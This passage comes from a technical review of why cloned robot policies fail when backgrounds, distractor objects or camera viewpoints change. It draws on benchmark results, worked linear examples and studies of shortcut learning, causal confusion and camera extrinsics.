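An earlier benchmark, V-D4RL, compares distractors seen in training with new ones, which DMC-VB does not do. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) tested two offline methods on it in *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*. DrQ+BC combines a reward estimate with cloning, as TD3-BC does, and trains on randomly altered copies of the images. Offline DV2, a model-based method, first learns to predict how the scene will develop and then trains a policy on imagined episodes. The distractor test did not include plain cloning.

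The distractions again changed the background, camera and body colour together, at low, moderate or high severity. The researchers mixed recordings with and without distractions in different proportions. The table gives the low-severity results, scored from 0 to 100.

| Method and training data | Plain scene | Training distraction | New distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ+BC, plain only | 79.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
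| DrQ+BC, half distracted | 72.3 | 82.2 | 8.5 |
| DrQ+BC, all distracted | 4.2 | 86.6 | 4.5 |
| Offline DV2, plain only | 28.7 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Offline DV2, half distracted | 22.5 | 16.0 | 17.7 |
| Offline DV2, all distracted | 29.4 | 29.7 | 18.6 |

DrQ+BC learned the task well in a distracted scene. Its policy scored 86.6 with the distraction it had trained on and 4.5 with a new one, so almost all of the loss came from a failure to generalize. The policy failed even in the plain scene when the training data had not included that scene.

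These training data varied little, however. The paper's appendix describes models trained on a single distraction or on a mixture of two. If DrQ+BC's data were built the same way, its policy was trained on only one or two visual versions of the task, and the test was closer to the zero-shot tests of a new wall or camera than to DMC-VB. Adding the second version raised the score on new distractions only from about 1 or 4 to 8.5, but that doesn't show how the policy would have done with hundreds of versions.

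Offline DV2, trained only on distracted images, kept 63% of its score when tested with a new distraction. To examine this, Lu and colleagues turned the model's internal state back into pictures. The pictures often showed the body in the correct pose but in front of the training background, so the internal state had captured the pose but not the new scene. When the model was trained on two distractions, the pictures could switch between the two backgrounds and body colours partway through an episode, which made the pose less reliable.

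This result differs from the one in DMC-VB, where the autoencoder, which also learned by reconstructing images, gave poor policies. The methods are not equivalent, because Offline DV2 also learns to predict sequences. Offline DV2's advantage disappeared at high severity. After training only on highly distracted images, it scored 25.4 with the training distraction and 5.2 with a new one. The random demonstrator that supplied its training data averaged 4.2.

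These results don't show that model-based methods generalize better, because the two methods were tested on different tasks and data. Lu and colleagues tested DrQ+BC on cheetah-run, with a million steps from medium and expert demonstrators, and Offline DV2 on walker-walk, with 100,000 steps of random actions. They chose data on which each method did well. In DMC-VB, plain cloning lost 4% of its score on the walker and 62% on the cheetah, so the choice of task alone might account for much of the difference. Random data may also cover a wider range of positions, and a score of 29 out of 100 has less room to fall than a score of 87.

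A fair comparison of Offline DV2 and DrQ+BC needs a task and dataset on which both methods learn a good policy when there are no distractors. Swapping the datasets would not have met this requirement. Without distractors, Offline DV2 scored about 10 on a smaller version of the cheetah data, and DrQ+BC scored 5.5 on the walker data.

### Larger networks and milder distractors

In 2025, Nikulin and colleagues called distractor benchmarks such as DMC-VB "not yet solved" and recorded easier data for their own experiments. They used 60 background videos, with small changes to the camera and the body's colour, and looked for the hardest setting in which cloning could still match the expert's performance. Each task had five million steps of demonstrations. The cloned policy had about 108 million parameters, more than 20 times as many as the policies in DMC-VB.

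| Task | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 840 | 823 |
| Walker-run | 735 | 749 |
| Hopper-hop | 300 | 253 |
| Humanoid-walk | 601 | 428 |

The cheetah lost only 2% of its score here, compared with 62% in DMC-VB, and the humanoid lost 29% instead of 86%. So cloning can work with moving backgrounds and cameras in some conditions, although the humanoid remains the most vulnerable of the tasks. The improvement may have come from the larger network, the additional demonstrations or the milder distractors, but the data don't separate their effects. Nikulin and colleagues describe using new videos only in a separate test of action prediction, so these scores may reflect performance with familiar backgrounds.

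More demonstrations probably helped. When Ortiz and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of their expert data, scores fell most on the harder tasks and with distractors present. Even in plain scenes, Lu and colleagues' cloned cheetah policy improved from 67 to 88 out of 100 when the training data grew from 100,000 to 500,000 steps.

Recent work on the problem also uses videos without recorded actions. A latent action model takes two successive frames and infers a code for what changed between them. A policy learns by cloning to predict these codes, and a small number of labelled demonstrations is then used to translate them into real actions. This is harder than ordinary cloning because a moving background also changes between frames, and nothing in the video marks it as irrelevant.

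Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, tested such models with background videos alone and then with camera and colour changes added. Their scores are fractions of what cloning achieves with every action labelled. Averaged over four tasks, an existing method called LAPO scored 0.35 in plain scenes, 0.13 with background videos and 0.08 with all three changes. The background videos caused most of the drop, but on three of the tasks they left scores so close to zero that the other changes could hardly lower them further. On the fourth task, the cheetah, the scores were 0.76, 0.34 and 0.24.

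Klepach and colleagues then separated each image into objects and kept the parts that best predicted the action. This raised the average to 0.24 with background videos and 0.22 with all three changes, recovering about half of the drop caused by the distractors.

Not every later method has been tested with the distractors. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) followed a 2023 study in using V-D4RL without them. Its new method performed about as well as cloning on the humanoid, but this is not evidence of progress on the problem Lu and colleagues left open, which was how to make methods like DrQ+BC generalize to unseen distractions.

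In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) used an outline of the robot or simulated body to guide a latent action model. The model still received the whole image, but only errors in predicting pixels inside the outline counted in training. On ten robot-arm tasks, its success rate relative to the expert was 83% in plain scenes and 84% with background videos as the only distractors. LAPO's fell from 85% to 64%.

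On four locomotion tasks where the camera and body colour also changed, the outlined model's score fell from 51% of the expert's to 38%. LAPO fell from 24% to 8%, and a rival method whose pretraining also included some recorded actions fell only from 61% to 57%. An outline removes the background from the training loss, but a new body colour or camera position changes the pixels inside the outline. This may be why the distractors still lowered the outlined model's score on the locomotion tasks, although those tasks also differ from the robot-arm tasks in other ways.

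## Why does a cloned policy come to depend on things that do not matter?

A cloned policy can come to depend on a wall or a camera angle in two ways. If the wall looked the same in every demonstration, the training loss does not constrain how the policy responds to a different wall. If the wall changed along with the action, the policy can lower its loss by relying on the wall. Each kind of failure takes different training data to prevent.

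### A fixed background leaves the response open

Suppose a robot must move its hand along a line to an object at position u, so that the correct action is u. The policy also receives b, the brightness of the background, which is 1 in every demonstration. A linear policy has three adjustable numbers, w1, w2 and c:

π(u, b) = w1·u + w2·b + c

Because b is always 1 during training, the output is w1·u + (w2 + c). As long as the object appeared in more than one position, the policy fits perfectly exactly when w1 = 1 and w2 + c = 0. Setting w2 and c to zero meets this condition, and so does setting w2 to 5 and c to −5. Both policies have zero training loss, but brightness affects only the second, which moves the hand by five units for every unit of brightness.

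Gradient descent, the usual training method, settles on one of these solutions by changing each number in small steps that reduce the loss. The step for c is proportional to the average error, and the step for w2 is proportional to the average of the error times b. Since b is 1, the two steps are always equal, and the difference w2 − c never changes. If training starts at w2 = k and c = 0, it must end with w2 − c = k and w2 + c = 0, which gives w2 = k/2 and c = −k/2. At a brightness of 1.5, the policy's output is then

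u + (k/2)·1.5 − k/2 = u + k/4

With k equal to 4 cm, the hand lands 1 cm to the same side of every object. The value of k has nothing to do with the task. It is the starting value of a weight, which programmers usually draw at random. A million more demonstrations at the same brightness would not remove its effect.

Adding recordings at a second brightness level, b = 1.2, would remove the dependence on brightness, because only w2 = 0 would fit both sets of recordings. But a neural network is more flexible than a line, and could respond correctly at 1 and 1.2 but wrongly at 1.5. This may be why adding a second distraction to the training data helped DrQ+BC so little on V-D4RL.

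A very small penalty on large weights would also give w2 = c = 0 in this example, but this result depends on the task. If the correct action were u + d, where d is a fixed offset, the penalty would split d equally between w2 and c. A brightness of 1.5 would then shift every action by d/4.

The scale of the inputs matters too. Suppose a programmer multiplies the brightness by 10 before the policy receives it, so that b is 10 in training and 15 in the test. Starting again from w2 = k and c = 0, training ends at w2 = k/101, and the shift is about k/20 instead of k/4. The rescaled data contain the same information and the final loss is still zero, but the policy responds differently to a new background.

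### Equal training scores, unequal policies

*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) found that rescaling has a large effect in practice. Park and Levine built OCBench, a set of 28 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with scripted demonstrators that imitate people's smooth, varied movements. The simulator runs at up to 200,000 steps per second, fast enough to train a policy on a constant stream of new demonstrations.

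Park and Levine gave the policies the true state instead of images and prepared this input in four ways. They scaled each number by hand, standardized all the numbers to the same range, or standardized them and then multiplied the x, y and z coordinates by 0.1 or by 10. On both tasks they tried, the four policies had almost identical training and validation errors, but their success rates differed substantially.

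To find out where the policies differed, Park and Levine had the scripted demonstrator compute a new plan from each state that a policy reached while controlling the robot, then compared the demonstrator's action with the policy's. The difference between the two actions correlated with success more closely than the validation error did. The policies had learned nearly the same actions for states like those in the demonstrations but different actions for other states.

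The result supports the idea that the training loss does not fully determine a policy's behaviour, and it shows that unlimited similar data does not fix this. It is indirect evidence about walls, because the coordinates that Park and Levine rescaled varied during training and mattered to the task, whereas a fixed wall does neither.

In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced similar objects that had been absent throughout training. They trained ACT, an image-based policy that predicts a short run of actions at a time, on 100 scripted demonstrations of each of two pick-and-place tasks. No training scene contained competing objects or containers, so a policy could find the right object by its colour, its shape or some mixture of the two with the same training loss.

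In the tests, Chavan and colleagues added other objects and containers, some of which matched the target in colour or shape. The policy's success rate fell from 98.5% to 39.5% on the task with a fixed container, and from 99.7% to 14.0% on the task where the container's position varied. On a real arm, the policy succeeded in 17 and 16 of 20 trials on the two tasks without the additions, and in none of 20 on either task with them.

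The robot could still carry out the movements. With three extra objects of the target's colour, it picked up the right object in only 39.2% of attempts on the second task. After a correct pick, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time and then placed it correctly 95.5% of the time. Two extra containers of the target's shape had almost no effect on picking, but they reduced correct placement after a successful pick and lift to 33.9%.

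The policy thus relied mainly on colour to find the object and on shape to find the container, although the demonstrations did not require it to. When Chavan and colleagues pasted artificial competitors into the same demonstrations, success in the crowded scenes rose to 100% and 64%. This is good evidence that the original demonstrations did not determine which cue the policy would use. The reliance on colour or shape may be specific to these objects, and a similar object beside the target is more distracting than a new wall behind it.

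### Do cloned policies look up the nearest recording?

In the linear example, a new background shifts the action slightly. A large network might instead replay a whole movement from its training data. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that diffusion policies trained on few demonstrations work like a lookup table, matching the current image to the most similar recorded image and outputting the actions that followed it.

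He et al. trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different position. They then put the cup between those positions, added unfamiliar objects, changed the lighting, and replaced the fixed camera's view with pictures of a cat and a dog. In every case, the robot's movement closely followed one of the 30 recordings. With unfamiliar images, the policy tended to follow the same one or two.

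They measured this with a similarity score:

S = 1 − d(movement, nearest recording) / d(nearest recording, second-nearest recording)

Here d is the average distance between matched points on two movements. An exact replay of a recording scores 1, and a movement halfway between two recordings scores 0.5. The scores stayed close to 1 even with distracting objects in view. The score does not measure whether the movement suits the scene, so a robot that reaches for the wrong place can score 1.

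Park and Levine's results on overfitting partly fit this account. A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on held-out data from the same source. In OCBench, success generally did not fall as the validation loss (the error on held-out data) rose, and it was much higher at the end of training than when validation loss was lowest. On two tasks, policies trained on 10,000 episodes did slightly better than policies trained on 30,000 or 50,000 episodes from the same distribution. Making the networks four times larger did not change this.

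One possible explanation is that an overfitted policy closely follows a nearby recording, which keeps the robot in situations that the demonstrations cover. If so, memorizing demonstrations can help a robot in familiar scenes, but it doesn't follow that memorization makes the robot sensitive to walls.

Lookup alone does not explain that sensitivity. Suppose a policy compares images pixel by pixel, and every recording shows the same white wall. The squared distance between two images is a sum over pixels, so a green wall adds nearly the same amount to the distance from every recording, except where the arm or the object covers the wall. The nearest recording therefore usually stays the same. The wall would determine the match only if it differed between recordings.

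The tests with a cup included a lookup method of this kind. It compared raw pixels and chose the correct recording in six of seven altered scenes, versus five for the diffusion policy. If a diffusion policy does look up recordings, it must compare them using learned features. The training loss does not determine how those features respond to an unfamiliar wall, which is the same problem as in the linear example.

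There is also evidence that lookup explains at most part of what cloned policies do. With the cup in familiar positions, the pixel method always chose the right recording but completed only 63.3% of the grasps, while the diffusion policy completed them all. This rules out plain pixel matching but not matching with learned features, because a lookup table that He and colleagues built on such features also completed every grasp.

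Their toy experiment suggests that memorization depends on the amount of data. A large diffusion model trained on 20 points from a star-shaped curve reproduced those points, but the same model trained on 100,000 points produced new points along the curve. All their robot experiments used small datasets, and they say it is uncertain whether the results hold for larger ones.

OCBench reports that rescaling the inputs changed how well policies performed even when they trained on a constant stream of new demonstrations and had no fixed set of recordings to memorize. Memorization therefore can't be the general reason why policies with equal training scores behave differently.

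### When the background predicts the action

A factor that varies together with the action creates a different problem, because the policy can learn to use it to predict the action. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot could learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and it would succeed in every training scene.

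A second linear example shows how training can favour the wrong cue. Let u be −1 when the object is on the left and 1 when it is on the right, and let the correct action again be u. In the recordings, the background v is −3 whenever the object is on the left and 3 whenever it is on the right. The policy is w1·u + w2·v, and both weights start at zero.

Any weights with w1 + 3·w2 = 1 fit the recordings perfectly. Because the values of v are three times as large as those of u, each training step changes w2 three times as much as w1. Training therefore ends at w1 = 0.1 and w2 = 0.3. With an object on the right, the background contributes 0.9 to the action and the object contributes 0.1.

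If the object is on the left but the background is from the right-hand recordings, the output is −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, so the hand moves most of the way to the wrong side. If v had taken the values −1 and 1 instead, both weights would be 0.5, and the hand would stop in the middle.

In the example with fixed brightness, a policy that started with no dependence on the background would have ended with none. Here both weights start at zero and training creates the dependence, so the dependence is a shortcut.

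### How combining datasets creates shortcuts

Such links can arise when researchers combine recordings from different laboratories, each with its own tasks, rooms and cameras. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed the problem mathematically in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They treat a large dataset as an equal mixture of sub-datasets. The variable u stands for the factors that matter, such as the object's position and the instruction, and v for those that do not, such as the viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset, u and v are independent.

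Their measure of the link uses entropy, H, which expresses uncertainty in bits. Choosing among eight equally likely positions involves 3 bits, since 2³ = 8. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits by which knowing v reduces the uncertainty about u. Xing and colleagues normalize it:

Ī(u, v) = 2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

The result is 0 when u and v are independent and 1 when each completely determines the other.

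Suppose two equally likely sub-datasets have no object positions and no viewpoints in common. We can then tell from the viewpoint which sub-dataset an image came from, but nothing more about the object's position, because viewpoint and position are independent within each sub-dataset. Identifying one of two equally likely sub-datasets takes one bit, so the mutual information between viewpoint and object position is exactly 1 bit.

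The entropy of u across the combined data is the average of its entropies in the two sub-datasets, plus the one bit for which sub-dataset it came from. The same holds for v. If C is the sum of all four entropies within the sub-datasets, then H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, and

Ī(u, v) = 2 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If each sub-dataset has one position and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the normalized value is 1. If each has four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the normalized value is 4/12, or one-third.

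The unnormalized mutual information is one bit in both cases. With C = 8, knowing the viewpoint still narrows the object's position from eight possibilities to four. More variety within the sub-datasets therefore leaves the viewpoint just as informative, but no longer sufficient to determine the position. A policy can fit the data perfectly from the viewpoint alone when C = 0, but when C = 8 it must also learn to find the object among four positions. A policy that can do that has less to gain from the viewpoint.

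Xing and colleagues also give a bound for sub-datasets that overlap. Let S be the total share of the data that consists of values found in both sub-datasets, added up over u and v and over the two sub-datasets, so that S runs from 0 to 4. The bound is

Ī(u, v) ≤ (4 − S) / (C + 4 − S)

With C = 8, it falls from one-third with no overlap to one-fifth with half overlap (S = 2) and zero with full overlap.

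This bound can fail when a shared value is more common in one sub-dataset than in the other. For example, suppose both sub-datasets contain objects on the left and right, filmed by cameras A and B. In the first, 90% of the objects are on the left and camera A films 90% of the recordings. In the second, both figures are 10%. Every value appears in both sub-datasets, so S is 4 and the bound is zero, but the true normalized mutual information is about 0.32. Breaking a shortcut therefore requires balancing how often each combination appears, as well as including every value in every sub-dataset.

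Xing and colleagues used a linear model to argue that the distance between sub-datasets also matters. Inputs that differ more between sub-datasets produce larger training steps, as in the example where v is three times as large as u. A policy may therefore learn to rely on a large difference in viewpoint before it learns to use a small difference in object position or wording.

### Separate clusters in a large robot dataset

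Xing and colleagues tested whether real data fit this model by examining 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings that many VLAs are pretrained on. They passed the first image of each recording through pretrained networks and compared the resulting features. The images within each sub-dataset were far less varied than those in ordinary image collections, and the sub-datasets formed clusters with little overlap. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

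Xing and colleagues also tested, in a simulator, three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment. The policies were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge sub-dataset. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in the RT-1 sub-dataset. The error looks like a shortcut, since the policies carried out a familiar task that did not match the instruction. The researchers did not identify which feature of the scene triggered the error, so this result is weaker evidence than an experiment that controls the link between scene features and tasks.

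### Viewpoints that predict the task

The controlled experiments used LIBERO, with the camera's viewpoint as the irrelevant factor. The robot had to put a bowl on a plate, and the bowl's starting position varied together with the instruction. Each of the two sub-datasets had its own set of positions and its own range of viewpoints. Xing and colleagues then tested positions from each sub-dataset with viewpoints from the other.

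The tested policies were a diffusion policy, a small VLA called MiniVLA and a fine-tuned π0. Human raters watched each attempt and scored it 1 for a clear shortcut, 0 for following the instruction and 0.5 for an unclear case, such as a hand that moved to a point between the two positions.

When each sub-dataset covered a narrow range of viewpoints and the two ranges were far apart, the policies relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together reduced the shortcut score, and the policies began to succeed. Using more bowl positions also helped the two VLAs but not the diffusion policy. Xing and colleagues suggest this is because the diffusion policy receives no instruction and must rely on the image alone.

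More variety lowered success when it created new links between viewpoint and task. In one test, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. MiniVLA's success fell to zero when the pairings were swapped. This result is hard to explain if policies only need to see more viewpoints, and it strongly supports the shortcut explanation.

The experiments do not show how common such shortcuts are, because Xing and colleagues deliberately chose viewpoint ranges in which each policy changed from relying on the shortcut to succeeding, and used different settings for different policies. The results do show that the link can cause the failure and that weakening the link can prevent it.

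They repeated the experiment on a real robot arm with π0, which had already been trained on a large and varied set of robot data. They fine-tuned it on 20 demonstrations of each of two tasks. The left camera filmed every demonstration of putting a tissue bag on a plate, and the right camera filmed every demonstration of putting a snack bag there. Both bags were always on the table, so the instruction and the viewpoint were the only cues to which one to move, and in training either cue was enough by itself.

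When the researchers gave the snack-bag instruction with the left camera's view, the robot tended to reach for the tissue bag. It followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction. They then tried two changes to the training data in a setup of the same kind, with these results for swapped pairings:

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each from one viewpoint | 0.6 | 20% |
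| Third object added, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Generated images added, showing each task from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object is the more informative change. The original two tasks were still tied to one viewpoint each, but each viewpoint now appeared with two different actions, so the policy could no longer fit the data from the viewpoint alone and had to use the instruction. The added demonstrations also made the dataset larger, which may account for some of the improvement.

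The images were generated with ZeroNVS, a model that predicts how a scene would look from another position. Using these images removed the link directly and reduced the shortcut without any new recordings. The lower success rate, 55% compared with 75%, may reflect errors in the generated images, but with so few trials the difference could also be due to chance.

Another experiment linked the object to both the camera and the background. The robot learned to move a banana in front of the left camera with a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon in front of the right camera without one. When the objects were swapped, the shortcut score was 0.8 on the real robot and 1.0 in a similar test in simulation. Digitally swapping the objects in the training images reduced both scores. Since the camera and the tablecloth changed together, the experiment can't show which of them the policy relied on.

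### A white background and the wrong pull

The clearest evidence of a shortcut from the background alone comes from Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*. Their robot had to take a book from a shelf. If the book stood alone, the demonstrator pulled it out horizontally. If another book lay on top, the demonstrator used a vertical pull to keep the upper book from falling. The 120 demonstrations came in three groups:

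| Target book | Background | Correct pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Under another book | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Under another book | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

The two kinds of pull were equally common overall, but 60 of the 80 demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull. The link between background and pull has a strength of about 0.48 on the normalized measure that Xing and colleagues use. The other 20 white-background demonstrations showed a vertical pull, so the data did contain evidence that the background does not determine the pull.

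A diffusion policy trained on these data succeeded in 44% of 25 trials, all with a white background. It often pulled horizontally when another book lay on top, and the upper book fell.

Agia and colleagues then removed about half of the demonstrations. To choose which ones, they ran the policy 25 times and estimated how much each recorded step had contributed to the robot's actions. They counted a contribution as positive when the run succeeded and negative when it failed. They then added up each demonstration's contributions to estimate how the success rate would change if that demonstration counted for more in training. The method, called CUPID, keeps the demonstrations with the highest estimates.

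This removed many of the demonstrations that linked the white background with the horizontal pull. A new policy trained on the remaining data, about half the original demonstrations, succeeded in 84% of trials, so a lack of data can't explain the first policy's failures. Two other methods, which selected demonstrations partly or entirely by their quality, removed the same number but gave almost no improvement, so the gain depended on which demonstrations the researchers removed.

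These results support the shortcut explanation, but Agia and colleagues never tested the first policy with stacked books in front of a dark background. If the white background caused the wrong pull, the policy should have done much better in that test. Without it, we can't rule out that the policy was simply poor at recognizing stacked books and that balancing the data helped it recognize them.

### The brake light and the earlier idea of causal confusion

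The idea that cloned policies can mistake a correlate of an action for its cause goes back to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's actions well, but a policy that follows it won't start braking, because the light is off until the car brakes. A policy that sees only the road drives better, even though it has less information.

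"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested whether cloned policies come to depend on things that do not matter by adding the previous action to the inputs of several simulated tasks and games. In Pong, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. The policy trained with the number had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than the policy trained without it, but earned a lower reward when it played. Experts often repeat an action, so copying the previous one predicts the demonstrations well but is of little use for playing the game.

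De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one without them, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. Park and Levine found the same pattern in OCBench, where policies that saw past states had lower losses but often lower success rates, even with unlimited data. They note that copying past actions may be the cause, but that a larger input can also be unfamiliar in more ways.

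The Pong experiment shows that a policy can learn a shortcut when researchers make one available. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues worked in simplified environments and added the misleading cue themselves. The driving results are more realistic but could have other explanations.

The policy's own actions affect the brake light, so the link between the light and braking changes as soon as the policy takes control, even in the same car on the same road. The robot's actions do not change the wall, so a shortcut based on the wall can work for months and then fail when someone redecorates. Only the wall is exogenous in the model of exogenous factors that Efroni and colleagues use.

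If the light always comes on when the driver brakes, or the wall is always green when the cup is on the right, the demonstrations alone cannot show which cue matters. De Haan and colleagues therefore propose gathering information from outside the recordings, either by trying out candidate policies in the environment or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations.

### Failures that neither explanation covers

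The humanoid's failure on DMC-VB does not fit either explanation well. The backgrounds and cameras varied between episodes, and the recordings were not designed to pair them with particular movements. The network could still have learned a shortcut by chance if it memorized video frames that appeared only once and their actions. That is unlikely for a small network trained on a million steps, so inaccurate readings of the body remain the more likely cause.

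## Why does moving the camera do more harm than changing the background?

Changing the background leaves a cup at the same place in the image, but moving the camera shifts it, even though the hand must still go to the same place on the table. A policy trained with one fixed camera learns a conversion from image position to arm movement that is correct only for that camera position, so after the camera moves, the policy can recognize the cup and still reach for the wrong spot.

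### How a 5° turn becomes a 9 cm miss

Take an image 64 pixels wide, the size Ortiz and colleagues used in DMC-VB, from a camera with a 60° field of view. The edge of the picture is 30° and 32 pixels from the centre, so an object at an angle α from the centre appears u pixels from it, where

u = 32 · tan α / tan 30° ≈ 55.4 · tan α

Suppose the cup stands one metre in front of the camera and x metres to the right of its centre line. Then tan α = x and u = 55.4x, so a cup 18 cm to the right appears 10 pixels right of centre. If the camera never moves, a policy can fit every demonstration by learning x = u / 55.4.

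Now someone turns the camera 5° to the right. The centre of the picture moves by tan 5° × 1 m, or about 9 cm, so a cup that was in the centre appears 4.8 pixels to the left. The policy still divides by 55.4, so it sends the hand about 9 cm to the left of the cup.

Many training programs shift each image at random by up to 4 pixels and keep the recorded action, so that the policy learns to tolerate small shifts. The 5° turn moves the cup by more than 4 pixels even in a 64-pixel image. In a 224-pixel image with the same field of view, it would move the cup by 17 pixels.

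This error doesn't depend on the starting weights, unlike the one in the earlier brightness example. Every policy that fits the demonstrations by converting u to x in this way misses by about 9 cm. A policy may happen to respond correctly to a new wall, but it needs another way to locate the cup if the camera is turned.

### Why a policy cannot ignore the camera

A cup that appears 10 pixels right of centre is 18 cm to the right if the camera points straight ahead, but 27 cm to the right if the camera has turned 5° to the right. The two scenes can look the same but require different reaches. To choose the correct reach, the policy must be given the camera's position and orientation relative to the robot (the camera extrinsics) or infer them from the image.

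The camera is an unusual control-irrelevant factor because the arm's best movement does not depend on where the camera is, but calculating that movement from the image does. A movable camera also violates Efroni and colleagues' assumption that each image comes from only one state, unless something in the image shows where the camera is.

A mark on the table could do that. Suppose the mark is also one metre away, at a known position r, and appears at pixel v. A small turn moves the mark and the cup by nearly the same number of pixels, so the policy can use

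x = r + (u − v) / 55.4

and remain nearly correct. With one fixed camera, however, v is the same in every demonstration, just as the brightness was. The training loss is equally low whether or not the policy uses the mark. Demonstrations from several camera positions make the mark necessary.

The robot's hand can also serve as a reference point, and it moves during every demonstration. A policy that learns to close the gap between the hand and the cup in the image should tolerate a small turn of the camera. But if the policy also receives joint readings, it can get the hand's position from those and use the image only to locate the cup. The 9 cm error then returns.

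Robot models usually output movements in coordinates fixed to the robot's base. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) points out that the input doesn't include the conversion from camera coordinates to base coordinates, so training has to build it into the network's weights. Recording with many cameras removes the single fixed conversion but makes the problem harder, because the same arm movement looks different from each camera while its recorded action stays the same. In *Grounding Actions in Camera Space*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) blame this mismatch for poor generalization in VLAs.

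### Turning the camera, moving it back and moving it around

Based on the geometry, some camera changes should do more harm than others. Turning the camera shifts the hand and the cup across the image together and barely changes the gap between them. Doubling the camera's distance halves the gap, so a policy that steers by the gap would move too little. Moving the camera 75° around the scene also changes the directions in which movements appear. A sideways movement of the hand then covers only about a quarter of its former width in the image (cos 75° ≈ 0.26), and a movement away from the original camera position looks mostly sideways.

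Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*. They trained a version of Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future video frames together with actions, using only the external camera. It succeeded in 93.2% of trials on standard LIBERO and 26.0% on the LIBERO-Plus tasks with a changed camera. Success was 61.3% when the camera turned in place, 21.4% when it moved around the scene and 7.5% when it moved back. The turns were much smaller than the movements around the scene, so the type of movement may not explain the whole difference.

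Comparing the same model's predicted frames with real frames from the same changed camera helps separate how well it sees the scene from how well it acts in it. When the camera moved around the scene, success fell from 53% at the mildest of five severity levels to 3% at the worst, but the predicted frames stayed about equally realistic. The model could still produce a plausible picture of the scene from the new viewpoint while choosing actions that failed.

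This is good evidence that an unfamiliar-looking image is not the whole problem, but weaker evidence that the model understood the scene, because the measure compares the general appearance of many frames and doesn't assess whether each one shows the right plan. When the camera moved back, the predicted frames got worse along with the actions, so in that case the model may also have had trouble with the image itself.

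*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) also attributes the failure to how models represent space rather than to the part that controls the arm. Its evidence is that a small adjustment to the visual features restores much of the performance lost when the viewpoint changes.

### The background as a camera reference

In most laboratories, the table, floor and wall stay in place relative to the robot, so any of them can serve as the mark in the example above. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether cloned policies use them this way.

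The researchers built six simulated tasks, such as lifting a block and putting a can in a bin, each in two versions. In the fixed version, the robot always stood at the same place relative to the table and floor. In the randomized version, the robot's place on the table and the table's place on the floor varied, so neither the table nor the floor showed where the camera was relative to the robot. In both versions, the camera positions varied over 180° around the scene and from 30° to 60° above it. They left out the wrist camera to isolate the effect of the external cameras.

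The image policy ACT did worse in the randomized version of all six tasks. Jiang and colleagues also trained policies that received the camera extrinsics, and this information helped most in the randomized version. In the fixed scenes, ACT had probably already inferred much of the camera's position from the table and floor. Extra variation could make a scene harder to learn, but that alone would not obviously explain why camera information helped more in the randomized version.

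The test is indirect because the researchers use the policy's success rate to infer what it relies on. A more direct test would be to train a policy in the fixed scenes, move only the table, and check whether the hand misses by the amount expected if the policy relies on the false reference.

Even so, the result connects background failures with camera failures. A policy trained with one camera doesn't need the background and ideally would ignore it, but a policy trained with many cameras may need it to locate the target. If the furniture later moves relative to the robot, a policy that relies on the background will err as though the camera had moved.

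Repainting a wall is a milder change because the wall's edges and corners stay in place and can still show where the camera is. The background tests in LIBERO-Plus changed textures but not geometry, so they would mostly miss this kind of failure. This failure may partly explain the finding that new backgrounds and new viewpoints compound, since a policy could use a familiar background to cope with a new viewpoint. Nobody has tested that explanation.

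### Giving the policy the camera's position

Jiang and colleagues supplied the extrinsics as a description of the line of sight through each pixel. The description has six numbers. Three give the direction of the line, d, and three give its moment, m, calculated from the camera's position C as a cross product:

m = C × d

The moment m is needed to distinguish parallel lines, because they have the same direction d. If a camera is 1 metre above the origin and points in the positive x direction, its central pixel's line of sight has d = (1, 0, 0) and m = (0, 1, 0). Raising the camera to 2 metres leaves d unchanged but changes m to (0, 2, 0). Moving the camera forward along this line of sight changes neither d nor m, because the line stays the same.

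The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks. ACT and Diffusion Policy had 1,500 trials per task and setting, and SmolVLA, a small VLA, had 500.

| Policy | Images only | Images and camera rays |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 25.4% | 35.3% |
| Diffusion Policy | 17.3% | 27.9% |
| SmolVLA | 31.3% | 43.1% |

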